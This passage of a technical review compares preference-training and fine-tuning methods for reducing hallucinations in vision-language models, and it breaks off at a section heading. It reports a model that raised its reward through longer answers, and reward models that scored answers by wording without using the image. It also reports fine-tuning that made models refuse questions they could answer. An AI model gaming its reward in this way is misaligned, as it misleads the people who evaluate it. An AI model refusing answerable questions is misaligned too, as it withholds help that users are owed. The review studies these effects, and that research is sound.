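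This matters most for hallucination rates measured per response. Suppose that each object a model mentions has an independent 5% chance of being absent from the image. A description that mentions eight objects then has a $1-0.95^8$, or about 34%, chance of including at least one absent object. With four objects, the chance is $1-0.95^4$, or about 19%. Mentioning half as many objects nearly halves the hallucination rate, although each mention is no more reliable.

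In this example, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image would stay at 5%, so it is a better guide to accuracy. AMBER, another benchmark of image descriptions, is useful because it also reports coverage, the share of the image's labelled objects that the description mentions.

### LLaVA-RLHF: paying people to compare answers

Sun and colleagues were the first to apply RLHF to a VLM in this way. They sampled pairs of answers from their SFT model and asked crowdworkers which answer had fewer hallucinations. If neither did, the crowdworkers chose the more helpful one. They collected 10,000 comparisons for $3,000.

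A reward model trained on these comparisons was easy to fool. It had started from the SFT model and often missed the same errors. Sun and colleagues gave it extra facts about each image, either five human-written captions or an annotator's reasons for the right answer. If a response mentioned a dog, the reward model could then check the captions for one. They also penalized length and rewarded correct answers to multiple-choice and yes/no questions, then trained the VLM with PPO on about 72,000 prompts.

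The table compares the SFT models with the same models after RLHF. LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality with GPT-4 as judge, MMBench consists of multiple-choice questions, and POPE consists of questions about whether particular objects are in the image.

| | 7B, SFT | 7B, RLHF | 13B, SFT | 13B, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench | 86.3 | 94.1 | 85.2 | 95.6 |
| MMHal-Bench score (0 to 6) | 1.76 | 2.05 | 2.43 | 2.53 |
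| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | 67% | 68% | 55% | 57% |
| POPE (F1) | 82.7 | 81.5 | 82.8 | 81.9 |
| MMBench | 52.1 | 51.4 | 57.5 | 60.1 |

RLHF made the answers more helpful, as judged by GPT-4, but did not reduce how often the model hallucinated. The MMHal-Bench score rose because the benchmark also rewards informative answers. Scores fell slightly on POPE at both model sizes and on MMBench at 7B.

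The extra facts and penalties did seem to prevent a worse result. With the 7B model and a 13B reward model, ordinary RLHF raised the LLaVA-Bench score to 93.4 but left the MMHal-Bench score at 1.8, the same as after SFT. Sun and colleagues found that the model had learned to get higher rewards by giving longer answers. Adding the facts and penalties raised the MMHal-Bench score to 2.1. Because both were added at once, it is unclear how much the captions contributed.

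Sun and colleagues did not try SFT on the answers that the crowdworkers preferred, so we can't tell from their study whether RLHF was the better use of the $3,000. Adding human-written questions, answers and captions to LLaVA's SFT data lowered the 7B model's hallucination rate from 76% to 67%, a larger change than any RLHF achieved on that measure.

Later tests had similar results. LLaVA-1.5 had only SFT, though on a larger and better mixture of data. Human evaluators in the RLHF-V study found false statements in 61.0% of its answers, compared with 72.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's. Yang and colleagues tested the 7B versions on AMBER and found that 34.7% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions mentioned objects that weren't in the image, compared with 46.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's.

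### RLHF-V: correcting the false segments

When an annotator chooses between two long descriptions of an image, the choice shows little about what is wrong with either. One may mention a chair that isn't there, while the other misreads a clock. Yu and colleagues instead asked annotators to rewrite only the false parts of a single answer. The original became the rejected answer, and the corrected version became the chosen one.

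They collected 1,400 such corrections of answers from Muffin, a 13B VLM. The corrected answers averaged 64 words, with 2.65 corrected segments each. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

Yu and colleagues also changed the DPO loss so that the corrected words counted for more. They replaced the log-probability of an answer with a weighted average over its tokens:

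$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big].$$

Here $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $y_c$ is the set of corrected tokens, and $N=|y_u|+\gamma|y_c|$. With $\gamma=5$, the value used in the experiments, 10 corrected tokens in an 80-token answer get 42% of the total weight, compared with 12.5% in an unweighted average.

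On Object HalBench, the share of responses that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. But the full recipe also included SFT on VQAv2, a set of short questions with human-written answers. The next table separates the stages, using human judgements of 146 answers. Each figure is the percentage of answers with a false statement of that kind.

| False statement about | Muffin | SFT on VQAv2 | SFT, then plain DPO | SFT, then weighted DPO |
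|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 33.6 | 34.3 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Positions | 16.4 | 17.1 | 11.6 | 7.5 |
| Numbers | 26.0 | 17.1 | 11.6 | 14.4 |
| Anything | 74.7 | 65.1 | 57.5 | 55.5 |

Half of the overall improvement came from SFT, which mainly reduced counting errors. DPO reduced invented objects and wrong positions, which SFT on short answers had not done. This is good evidence that the corrections taught the model something new, but not that DPO was needed to learn it, because Yu and colleagues did not use SFT on the corrected answers. Their experiment compares DPO on descriptions with SFT on short answers.

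The evidence for weighting the corrected words is weak. The weighted and plain versions of DPO differed by three answers out of 146 overall, and plain DPO was better on numbers.

With 200 corrections, Yu and colleagues reached roughly the same hallucination rate as when they trained the same model on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's human comparisons. They don't state what a correction cost. At 30 cents each, 2,200 comparisons cost $660, so 200 corrections would be cheaper at any price below $3.30 each. That price seems achievable for a 64-word answer, though carefully rewriting a description takes longer than choosing between two.

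The final model scored 4.4 points lower than Muffin on the part of LLaVA-Bench that tests detailed description and 6.1 points lower on complex reasoning, but 3.8 points higher on conversation. Yu and colleagues nevertheless write that the method does not sacrifice helpfulness. GPT-4V, the model's strongest competitor, had a similar rate of responses with a false object, at 13.6%, but its answers named 2.1 times as many objects.

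### RLAIF-V: replacing the annotators with a model

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds preference pairs without human judgements. The model being trained writes several answers to the same prompt. A language model splits each answer into claims and turns each claim into a yes/no question. For example, "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" An open VLM responds to the questions, and in each pair the answer with fewer rejected claims becomes the chosen one.

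Splitting the answers into separate claims was essential, since a judge that cannot rank two long descriptions may still be able to check one fact. When the same judge rated whole answers, people agreed with 66.7% of its preferences, and DPO on the resulting pairs reduced the share of responses with false objects on Object HalBench only from LLaVA-1.5's original 54.5% to 53.1%. When the judge rated separate claims, agreement rose to 96.7% and the hallucination rate fell to 20.6%.

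Yu and colleagues repeated the process four times, using 4,000 prompts per round and sampling new answers each time from the latest version of the model. With eight A100 processors, making the preference pairs for the 7B LLaVA-1.5 took 48 hours and training took 6 hours.

The final 7B model had false objects in 10.5% of its Object HalBench responses, compared with 12.6% for its judge, a 34B model. In human evaluation over a wider range of errors, the share of the 7B model's answers with a false statement fell from 67.1% to 44.5%. A 12B model that served as its own judge also improved, from 52.7% to 35.6%.

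RLAIF-V removes pairs in which the chosen answer is too short, until the chosen and rejected answers differ in length by less than one word on average. This is meant to keep the model from simply learning to write less. In Yang and colleagues' tests on AMBER, RLAIF-V's coverage was slightly lower than LLaVA-1.5's (50.4% compared with 51.6%), but far fewer of its descriptions included a false object (16.2% compared with 34.7%).

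But RLAIF-V's main ablations do not include SFT on the chosen answers, which came from the model itself. That run would have tested whether the rejected answers add anything beyond what the model learns by imitating its own better answers.

### Why it matters who wrote the pairs

Suppose a model tends to add an imaginary pedestrian to its description of every street scene. A preference pair made by inserting an imaginary bicycle into a correct description doesn't address that error. The developer can target it directly by sampling two descriptions from the model and pairing them when only one includes the pedestrian.

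Results on AMBER fit this account. Yang and colleagues retested several models built from the 7B LLaVA-1.5, which had false objects in 34.7% of its descriptions. The rate was about the same for POVID (34.3%), whose rejected answers contain inserted mistakes, and for HA-DPO (35.6%), which used answers that GPT-4 had corrected. It fell to 16.2% for RLAIF-V, which used freshly sampled pairs. These methods also differed in their prompts, judges and amount of training, so the source of the pairs is not the only possible explanation.

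An experiment in the RLAIF-V study controls for more of this. Yu and colleagues took the prompts from the RLHF-V dataset and trained LLaVA-1.5 on three sets of pairs:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Responses with a false object |
|---|---|---|
| Human correction | Original answer from another model | 28.5% |
| Human correction | LLaVA-1.5's own answer | 25.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5's own better answer | LLaVA-1.5's own worse answer | 10.1% |

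The human corrections were more accurate than the model's own better answers, but they worked much less well. Yu and colleagues suggest that when two answers come from different writers, the model learns to tell the writers apart by their style, whereas two answers from the same model differ mainly in which claims are true. None of the original answers in that dataset came from LLaVA-1.5, which may explain why even human-corrected pairs transferred poorly.

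Amirloo and colleagues, at Apple, started every run from LLaVA-1.6 so that differences between base models wouldn't affect the comparison. They compared DPO on fixed datasets with online DPO, using a 34B model as judge. They also tried a mixture, drawing each pair from either source with equal probability. The mixture worked best where the two sources improved different things. This makes sense, since a fixed dataset can contain better answers than the model would write, while online pairs contain the mistakes it currently makes.

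In the same study, Amirloo and colleagues proposed a way to collect the model's own mistakes without a judge. They hide part of the image from the language model by masking its attention, then have it write a variation on a good reference answer. The model fills the gaps with likely details, and the result becomes the rejected answer. A second model checks that it differs from the reference in meaning and not just in wording. Amirloo and colleagues report that these pairs were competitive with much larger datasets that relied on people or GPT-4V.

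### What DPO adds to SFT on the corrected answers

Yang and colleagues ran the comparison missing from the three earlier studies. They had LLaVA-1.5 answer 4,800 prompts from the RLAIF-V dataset. GPT-4V checked each sentence of the answers and rewrote the wrong ones with as few changes as possible. In the SFT stage, the model trained for two epochs (passes through the data) on these corrected answers and on the dataset's preferred answers. In the DPO stage, it trained for four more epochs to prefer both kinds of answer to its original ones. Yang and colleagues call the combination OPA-DPO, for on-policy alignment.

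The table shows the results with each stage alone and with both. The last column is from Object HalBench and the other two are from AMBER.

| Model and training | Descriptions with a false object | Coverage | Mentioned objects that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, start | 34.7% | 51.6% | 16.0% |
| 7B, SFT | 23.2% | 52.8% | 9.5% |
| 7B, DPO | 22.6% | 48.0% | 7.6% |
| 7B, SFT then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% | 4.3% |
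| 13B, start | 31.8% | 51.9% | 13.7% |
| 13B, SFT | 21.4% | 54.1% | 8.9% |
| 13B, DPO | 27.5% | 50.4% | 9.5% |
| 13B, SFT then DPO | 12.8% | 48.3% | 5.5% |

SFT alone removed about a third of the faulty descriptions at both sizes and raised coverage, probably because GPT-4V could add important details that the model had missed. DPO alone reduced false statements about as well as SFT at 7B but clearly less well at 13B, and it lowered coverage at both sizes. A developer with a set of corrected answers should therefore begin with SFT.

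DPO then cut the remaining faulty descriptions by about half at 7B and by 40% at 13B. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that preference training reduces false statements beyond what SFT on the same corrections achieves. The combined model did train for longer, and Yang and colleagues did not run SFT for the extra four epochs. But more SFT seems unlikely to have closed the gap, because when they varied the amount of data, more examples barely helped SFT while they helped DPO a great deal.

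Measurements of the trained models suggest that SFT and DPO play different roles. DPO without SFT hardly changed the probability of GPT-4V's corrected answers, as expected, since DPO's updates shrink once the margin has grown. SFT moved the 7B model far from its starting point, with an average per-token KL divergence of 0.276 on a sample of corrected answers. DPO then moved it only 0.025 from the SFT model, but this halved the hallucination rate.

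Part of the improvement came from two terms added to the standard DPO loss. One penalised the model for making the chosen answers less likely, and the other required it to favour a good answer more strongly with the intact image than with a partly masked one. Without these terms, the 7B model included false objects in 16.2% of descriptions instead of 11.6%, and it got stuck repeating itself in 15.1% of them. A developer who runs standard DPO after SFT should therefore expect a smaller gain than the headline figures and watch for descriptions that repeat without ending.

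### The price in completeness

The combined training also made the descriptions less complete. The 7B model's coverage fell from 52.8% after SFT to 47.9% after DPO, below its starting level. Yang and colleagues describe this as a slightly conservative strategy of avoiding uncertain claims. On POPE, the final 7B model was more often right when it reported an object, but its overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%.

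Mentioning fewer objects accounts for only a small part of the improvement. The drop in coverage means that the model mentioned roughly 9% fewer of the objects present. If it had made 9% fewer claims overall, with the same error rate per claim, the share of faulty descriptions would have fallen from 23.2% to about 21%, but it fell to 11.6%. The share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image also fell by more than half. The omitted objects were probably ones the model had low confidence in, so some of this gain may still come from dropping the riskiest claims rather than from recognizing objects more accurately.

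The final 7B model scored 79.5 for detailed description on LLaVA-Bench, up from 74.4 before training, even though it named fewer of the objects in AMBER's images. Developers who rely on a general quality score could therefore miss a drop in coverage, so they need to measure coverage separately.

Whether DPO is worthwhile after SFT then depends on whether false objects or omissions do more harm. At 7B, DPO removed false objects from about 12 in every 100 descriptions and lowered coverage by 5 points. That is worthwhile for someone who cannot see the picture and so cannot notice an invented step or doorway. It is less attractive for indexing a photo archive, where leaving an object out of the description may mean that nobody finds the photo.

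## Preference training that ignores the image

A model can learn a preference without using the image if the better answer is recognisable from its wording alone. It may then not learn to check its statements against the picture, as the studies of image description assumed it would. In one case where this seems to have happened, *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that deleting every image from the preference data made no noticeable difference to the result.

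### DPO with and without the pictures

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small VLM, with DPO on 10,000 pairs from Silkie, a dataset of judged answers from 12 VLMs. They then repeated the training without the images, using only the questions and answer pairs. On MMHal-Bench, the original model scored 2.11 out of 6. DPO with the images raised this to 2.28, and DPO without them did about as well or slightly better.

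A gain of 0.17 points on 96 questions is small, so the test could have missed a modest benefit from the images. But other results also suggest that the models learned little about images from the pairs. After DPO with images, the share of Bunny's responses on Object HalBench that mentioned a false object rose from 43.0% to 44.3%. Adding more pairs did not help. When LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained on the same pairs, its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 57% to 65%.

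### How the loss can fall without the image

Suppose a photo shows a blue bus at a stop. The chosen answer is "A blue bus is waiting at a stop", and the rejected answer adds "while several people chat nearby", though nobody is there. If rejected answers in the dataset tend to contain extra details like this, the model can lower its loss by making such details less likely for every photo, including photos with people in them.

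Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split the model's preference into two parts that make this explicit. With $v$ for the image and $q$ for the question,

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid v,q)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid q)}}_{\text{text alone}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid q)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid v,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid q)}}_{\text{added by the image}}.$$

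The DPO loss depends only on the total margin between the preferred and rejected responses, so training can widen that margin through the text part alone. Since a pair's gradient weight shrinks as its margin grows, the pair then does little to train the model to use the image.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Song and colleagues' evidence that DPO improved the image encoder. Their preference pairs came from visual reasoning questions, where a wrong number often reads just as well as the right one, so the wording probably offered fewer clues about which answer was preferred.

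### Keeping the answer fixed and changing the image

Wang and colleagues proposed a fix called mDPO, which adds pairs in which only the image differs. In the bus example, the model receives the same question and answer, "A blue bus is waiting at a stop", once with the full photo $v_w$ and once with a crop $v_l$ that shows mostly pavement. Training teaches it to prefer the pairing with the full photo.

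Write $\Delta(y;v)$ for the change in an answer's log-probability, given image $v$, since the start of the stage. The image loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w;v_w)-\Delta(y_w;v_l)]\big).$$

If training raises the log-probability of the sentence about the bus by 20 with both images, the two changes cancel and the loss stays at 0.693, so the model can no longer lower the loss by favoring certain wording regardless of the image. If the log-probability rises by 10 with the full photo and falls by 20 with the crop, the loss drops to 0.049.

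Another term, the anchor, guards against the fall in the chosen answer's likelihood that DPO can cause:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w;v_w)-\delta\big).$$

With $\delta=0$, the value used in the main experiments, this loss rises whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely. mDPO adds both terms to the ordinary DPO loss with equal weight. The table shows each term's contribution for Bunny.

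| Training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench responses with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO and image term | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| All three (mDPO) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The image term alone raised the MMHal-Bench score more than the anchor alone, but together they raised it by more than twice the sum of their separate gains. This is probably because the image loss, like DPO, only compares two likelihoods, so the model can lower the loss even as both likelihoods fall. The anchor prevents this, but it also rewards the model for imitating the chosen answer, much as SFT does. Wang and colleagues did not test SFT on the chosen answers, so their results show that mDPO improves on DPO but not that it improves on SFT.

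About half of mDPO's lead over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from the 12 questions with a false premise about the image, where the score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. On AMBER, the share of Bunny's descriptions with a false object fell from 64.9% to 37.7%, but the descriptions also became less complete, with coverage falling from 75.6% to 67.4%. This 8-point loss seems too large to call minor, as Wang and colleagues do. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, mDPO cut the share of descriptions with a false object from 34.7% to 24.5% and slightly increased coverage.

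After preference training with unrelated photos as the rejected images, Bunny still mentioned a false object in 40.7% of its Object HalBench responses, compared with 27.0% when the rejected images were crops of the original. An unrelated photo is too easy to tell apart from the original, because the model can do it from the rough topic alone.

### Later tests of the image term

A single rejected image shows the model only one way for a picture to be wrong. If it always shows a green apple in place of a red one, the model may learn about colour and still confuse apples with pears. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore rank the right image above three wrong ones:

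$$-\log\frac{e^{\beta\Delta(y_w;v_w)}}{e^{\beta\Delta(y_w;v_w)}+\sum_{i=1}^{3}e^{\beta\Delta(y_w;v_i)}}.$$

MISP-DPO picks wrong images that differ from the right one in varied ways. For a photo of a fruit cake, it chose differently decorated cakes, sandwiches, and scenes where a cake was present but not the main subject. With only one wrong image, its image loss is the same as mDPO's.

They trained LLaVA-1.5 and two stronger models on the RLHF-V corrections. The table gives hallucination rates on MMHal-Bench.

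| Training | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 51.0% | 22.3% | 18.1% |
| DPO | 37.5% | 18.8% | 11.5% |
| mDPO | 49.8% | 21.3% | 14.9% |
| DPO and three random images | 36.5% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| MISP-DPO | 32.3% | 13.5% | 11.5% |

In this retest, mDPO did worse than plain DPO on all three models, the reverse of the original result. The setup may have put mDPO at a disadvantage. It used $\beta=0.1$, as in the original experiments, but MISP-DPO did poorly at that value and used 0.5. Li, Wang and colleagues also describe mDPO's rejected image as one made by diffusion, whereas Wang and colleagues had recommended crops. Still, plain DPO clearly helped in this test, and on the strongest model MISP-DPO only matched plain DPO's hallucination rate. An image term seems worth trying when plain DPO fails, but it isn't a standard requirement.

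Feng and colleagues also found that image preferences helped less when the answer pairs were already good. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs from RLAIF-V with a modified preference loss, using images with the most informative regions masked as the rejected images. Removing the image term raised the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate only from 36% to 38%, while removing the answer term raised it to 45%. Using a black image as the rejected image gave 41%, so part of the benefit may come from teaching the model to notice damaged pictures rather than to read pictures more carefully.

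*Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives little evidence about whether DPO-trained models use images. It reports that removing a helpful caption from the prompt hardly changed the models' preferences. But the image stayed, and a model that read it well might not need the caption.

Preference training can also teach a model to discount images without teaching it to weigh them better against text. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO on 1,834 pairs in which an image of a passage supported a false answer. Afterwards the model followed misleading images less often. But in one of the two orders in which an image and conflicting text could be presented, it favoured the text even more strongly than before.

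### Reward models have the same weakness

RLHF has the same problem because its reward model is trained on the same kind of pairs. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from InternVL2-8B on three datasets and measured how often each model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one in held-out pairs from the same dataset. One of the datasets, VLFeedback, comes from the group that made Silkie.

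| Dataset | With images | Images removed for testing only | Images removed for training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 82.5% | 85.4% |
| POVID | 100.0% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 84.3% | 85.5% |

A reward model without access to the images was nearly as accurate as one with access. In POVID, inserted mistakes often came with unrequested descriptive details, and the reward model learned to penalize those details. Answer length explained only a little of the text-only model's accuracy.

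These shortcuts fail on other data. Average accuracy fell from 91.4% on pairs from the training dataset to 68.1% on pairs from the other two datasets, and the POVID-trained reward model scored 47.8% in one test, worse than guessing. When that model picked the best of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B, the LLaVA-Bench score was 69.6, compared with 73.3 for a single answer.

Li, Wen and colleagues reduced the problem by training a text-only reward model alongside the main one. They weighted each pair by the text-only model's loss divided by the sum of both losses, so pairs that require the image count for more. A pair gets a weight of 0.5 if both losses are 0.1, and 0.8 if the text-only loss is 2 and the main loss is 0.5. Accuracy on other datasets rose to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training dataset fell slightly to 90.2%.

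Newer reward models' scores vary widely on VL-RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two answers. *Learning What Matters* (2026) lists three 7B reward models that scored 79.8%, 65.3% and 50.5% on the benchmark's hallucination pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A low score on these pairs is a clear warning. Even a high overall score doesn't prove that a model uses the image, since *MSRL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on text alone can improve multimodal reward models.

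Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained two reward models on separate halves of a set of altered captions. The two had similar benchmark accuracy, but their scores for judging hallucinations differed by 6.4 points. Another of their reward models learned to prefer human captions to a VLM's captions of the same images. It was right on only 36% of pairs in another benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, and when choosing among a model's captions it favoured the ones with more hallucinations. It had apparently learned to tell who wrote a caption rather than whether the caption was true.

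### A blank-image check before paying for preference training

A developer can measure how much the preferences depend on the image with a small experiment. The developer holds out about 1,000 preference pairs, trains two small reward models on a subset of the rest, one with images and one without, and compares their accuracy on the held-out pairs. A developer who already has a reward model or a VLM judge can instead score each pair twice, once with the real image and once with a blank one. This is quicker, but it only measures how much that particular judge uses the image, and another model could learn to predict more of the preferences from the wording alone.

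*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) gives a useful way to express the result, which allows for lucky guesses:

$$\rho_{\text{blind}}=\frac{a_{\text{blind}}-c}{a_{\text{image}}-c}.$$

Here $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with the image, and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, 0.5 for pairs. A value near 0 means the preference depends on the image, and a value near 1 means the text alone is enough to predict it. For the reward models that Li, Wen and colleagues trained with and without images, the value is 0.95 for VLFeedback, 0.99 for POVID and 0.96 for RLHF-V.

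A blank image is an unusual input, and *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that it is only a proxy for visual dependence. A good second test is to edit the image so that the right answer changes. If the developer recolours the bus from blue to red, the preference should switch from "A blue bus" to "A red bus".

Pairs with a high value can still be useful. If they are meant to teach tone or brevity, the image may not matter. Training on the RLHF-V pairs, which had a value of 0.96, reduced LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 51.0% to 37.5% in the test by Li, Wang and colleagues. The model may have learned which kinds of statement are usually false, which would reduce hallucinations even if its vision didn't improve. But a prompt asking it to leave out doubtful details, or SFT on the chosen answers, might make it just as cautious with less work.

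To make the model use the image more, a developer can keep the pairs that the text-only reward model gets wrong or collect more like them. Before paying for the full stage, the developer can test whether the images contribute anything by doing a small DPO run with and without them, like the one on Bunny.

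## Declining questions that cannot be answered

SFT trains models to decline questions they cannot answer more reliably than DPO does, but it can also make them decline questions they would have answered correctly. Preference training sometimes balances answering and declining better, mostly when the prompt also allows the model to decline. It is much less clear how often the trained models refuse ordinary questions, because the main tests hardly measure this.

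### Missing evidence and missing knowledge

Suppose a sharp photo shows a woman walking across a bridge. Every model should decline to say where she is going, because nobody can tell from the photo. Someone who recognises the bridge may know who designed it, so whether a model should decline that question depends on what the model has learned. Refusing a harmful request differs from both cases, because the model may well be able to answer it.

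One set of demonstrations can teach any model to decline the question about the woman, but the right demonstration for the question about the designer depends on whether the model knows the name. Demonstrating "I don't know" teaches a model that knows the name to withhold a correct answer, while demonstrating the name teaches a model that doesn't know it to guess, as overly detailed descriptions do. A developer therefore has to find out what a model knows before choosing its training answers.

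### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for LLaVA-1.5 in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*. They adapted a method that *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) developed for text-only models, and called the resulting dataset Visual-Idk, for "I don't know".

The questions came from InfoSeek, a benchmark that asks for outside knowledge about what a picture shows. A stronger VLM removed questions with unclear images or imprecise answers, and those a model could answer by reading text in the picture. A wrong answer to one of the remaining questions therefore probably reflects missing knowledge rather than a failure to see what is in the picture.

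The model then answered each question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. If at least seven answers were correct, the question counted as known. Otherwise it counted as unknown, even if the model had been right six times. The final dataset had 20,000 training questions and 3,000 test questions, about 60% known and 40% unknown. Each question gave one preference pair:

| Question | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
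|---|---|---|
| Known | The correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Unknown | "I don't know" | The model's most confident wrong answer |

SFT used only the chosen answers. Besides DPO, Song, Hu and colleagues tested two preference methods that need no reference model. One was odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds a preference term to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right),\qquad \text{odds}(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}.$$

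If the model gives the chosen answer, "I don't know", a probability of 0.2 and the wrong answer a probability of 0.5, their odds are 0.25 and 1. The preference part of the loss, before multiplying by the weight $\lambda$, is then 1.61. Swapping the two probabilities lowers it to 0.22. The other method, contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), also compares the two answers directly while keeping the model close to the chosen answers.

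### SFT declines more, DPO answers more

The table gives the results for the 7B model as percentages of all test questions. "Declined" counts only refusals of unknown questions, and the total is what Song, Hu and colleagues call the truthful rate. In the last three columns, the prompt included two examples, one of them a refusal, and an instruction to say so when the answer was unknown.

| Training | Correct | Declined | Total | Correct, with examples | Declined, with examples | Total, with examples |
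|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 1.8 | 47.6 | 45.5 | 12.4 | 57.9 |
| SFT | 34.4 | 32.7 | 67.1 | 27.6 | 36.8 | 64.4 |
| DPO | 51.9 | 5.5 | 57.4 | 45.3 | 17.8 | 63.1 |
| CPO | 44.4 | 13.9 | 58.3 | 42.8 | 24.5 | 67.3 |
| ORPO | 45.9 | 14.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 26.5 | 66.5 |

Without examples, SFT has the highest truthful rate by 7 points. The paper's text reports ORPO as the highest, at 60.0, but its table contradicts this. The SFT model declined about 82% of the unknown questions, and the DPO model about 14%. SFT lowered the rate of correct answers by 11.4 points, while DPO raised it by 6.1.

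With examples in the prompt, CPO scored highest at 7B and ORPO at 13B. The 13B model scored 76.6 with ORPO, 69.4 without training and 67.3 with SFT, so SFT made it worse overall. Without examples, SFT still scored highest at 13B, with 73.5 against ORPO's 66.2.

SFT lost many correct answers even though 60% of its training examples were correct answers to known questions. One possible reason is that "I don't know" is a single fixed phrase, while correct answers all differ. Suppose the SFT model gives the phrase a probability of 40% and three possible names 30%, 20% and 10%. The phrase is the most likely single answer, and the test used the most likely word at each step, so the model would decline even though the names have a combined probability of 60%. Training on a preference pair for a known question directly penalizes the phrase.

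The training settings also favoured stronger refusal under SFT. SFT used a learning rate ten times that of the preference methods, though it made one pass through the data instead of three. ORPO's loss includes the SFT loss, so its milder effect may be partly due to its lower learning rate.

### Where DPO started

It is unclear whether DPO started from the SFT model. Song, Hu and colleagues write that it did, which would make this a test of SFT followed by DPO. But the DPO model rightly declined only 5.5% of questions, close to the original model's 1.8% and far below the SFT model's 32.7%. In one published example, the DPO model also gives the same wrong answer as the original model, "Thomas Telford".

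The simpler explanation for DPO's weak effect is that it started from the original LLaVA-1.5, since DPO is poor at introducing answers the reference model almost never gives. It could instead have started from the SFT model and undone most of the refusals SFT had taught, since 60% of the pairs reject "I don't know" and only 40% prefer it. There is a precedent in text-only training on harmful requests, where *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that DPO after SFT cut wrongful refusals from 40.5% to 11.0%.

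The practical meaning of this result depends on which model DPO started from. If it started from the SFT model, DPO removed too many good refusals along with the bad ones. If it started from the original model, the experiment compares DPO with SFT and gives no evidence about adding DPO after SFT. The second reading seems more likely, so the DPO row probably doesn't show what to expect from the usual recipe of SFT followed by DPO.

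### How much a refusal has to be worth

The truthful rate treats a right refusal as equal to a correct answer, but a user who asks who designed a bridge would normally prefer the name. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a right refusal $v$ and everything else 0. Without examples in the prompt, SFT scores $34.4+32.7v$ per 100 questions and DPO scores $51.9+5.5v$. SFT is better when

$$v>\frac{51.9-34.4}{32.7-5.5}=\frac{17.5}{27.2}\approx 0.64.$$

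ORPO is never the best of the three under this scoring, although it looks like a compromise between the other two. It scores higher than DPO only when $v$ exceeds about 0.70, and at those values SFT scores higher than both.

If the prompt can include examples, CPO with examples has the highest score in the table for values of $v$ between about 0.48 and 1.02, and DPO without examples is best below that range. So the case for SFT at 7B depends heavily on whether the developer controls the prompt.

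This calculation leaves out the harm of a wrong answer, which is the usual reason to teach refusal. If each wrong answer carries a penalty $c$ and DPO gives $D$ more wrong answers per 100 questions than SFT, SFT is better when $27.2v+cD>17.5$. With $D=20$ and $c=0.5$, the threshold for $v$ falls from 0.64 to 0.28. Song, Hu and colleagues do not report wrong answers separately from wrongful refusals, so $D$ is unknown. It is probably well above zero, because the DPO model answered most of the unknown questions instead of declining them.

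A test set with 40% unknown questions also makes any method that declines often look better than it would with fewer such questions. If only 10% of users' questions were beyond the model, SFT's advantage in right refusals would shrink from 27 points to about 7. Its 17.5-point deficit in correct answers would grow to about 26 points, assuming the whole deficit was on known questions. Leaving aside the harm done by wrong answers, a right refusal would then have to be worth nearly four correct answers to justify SFT.

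### Whether the models learned what they know

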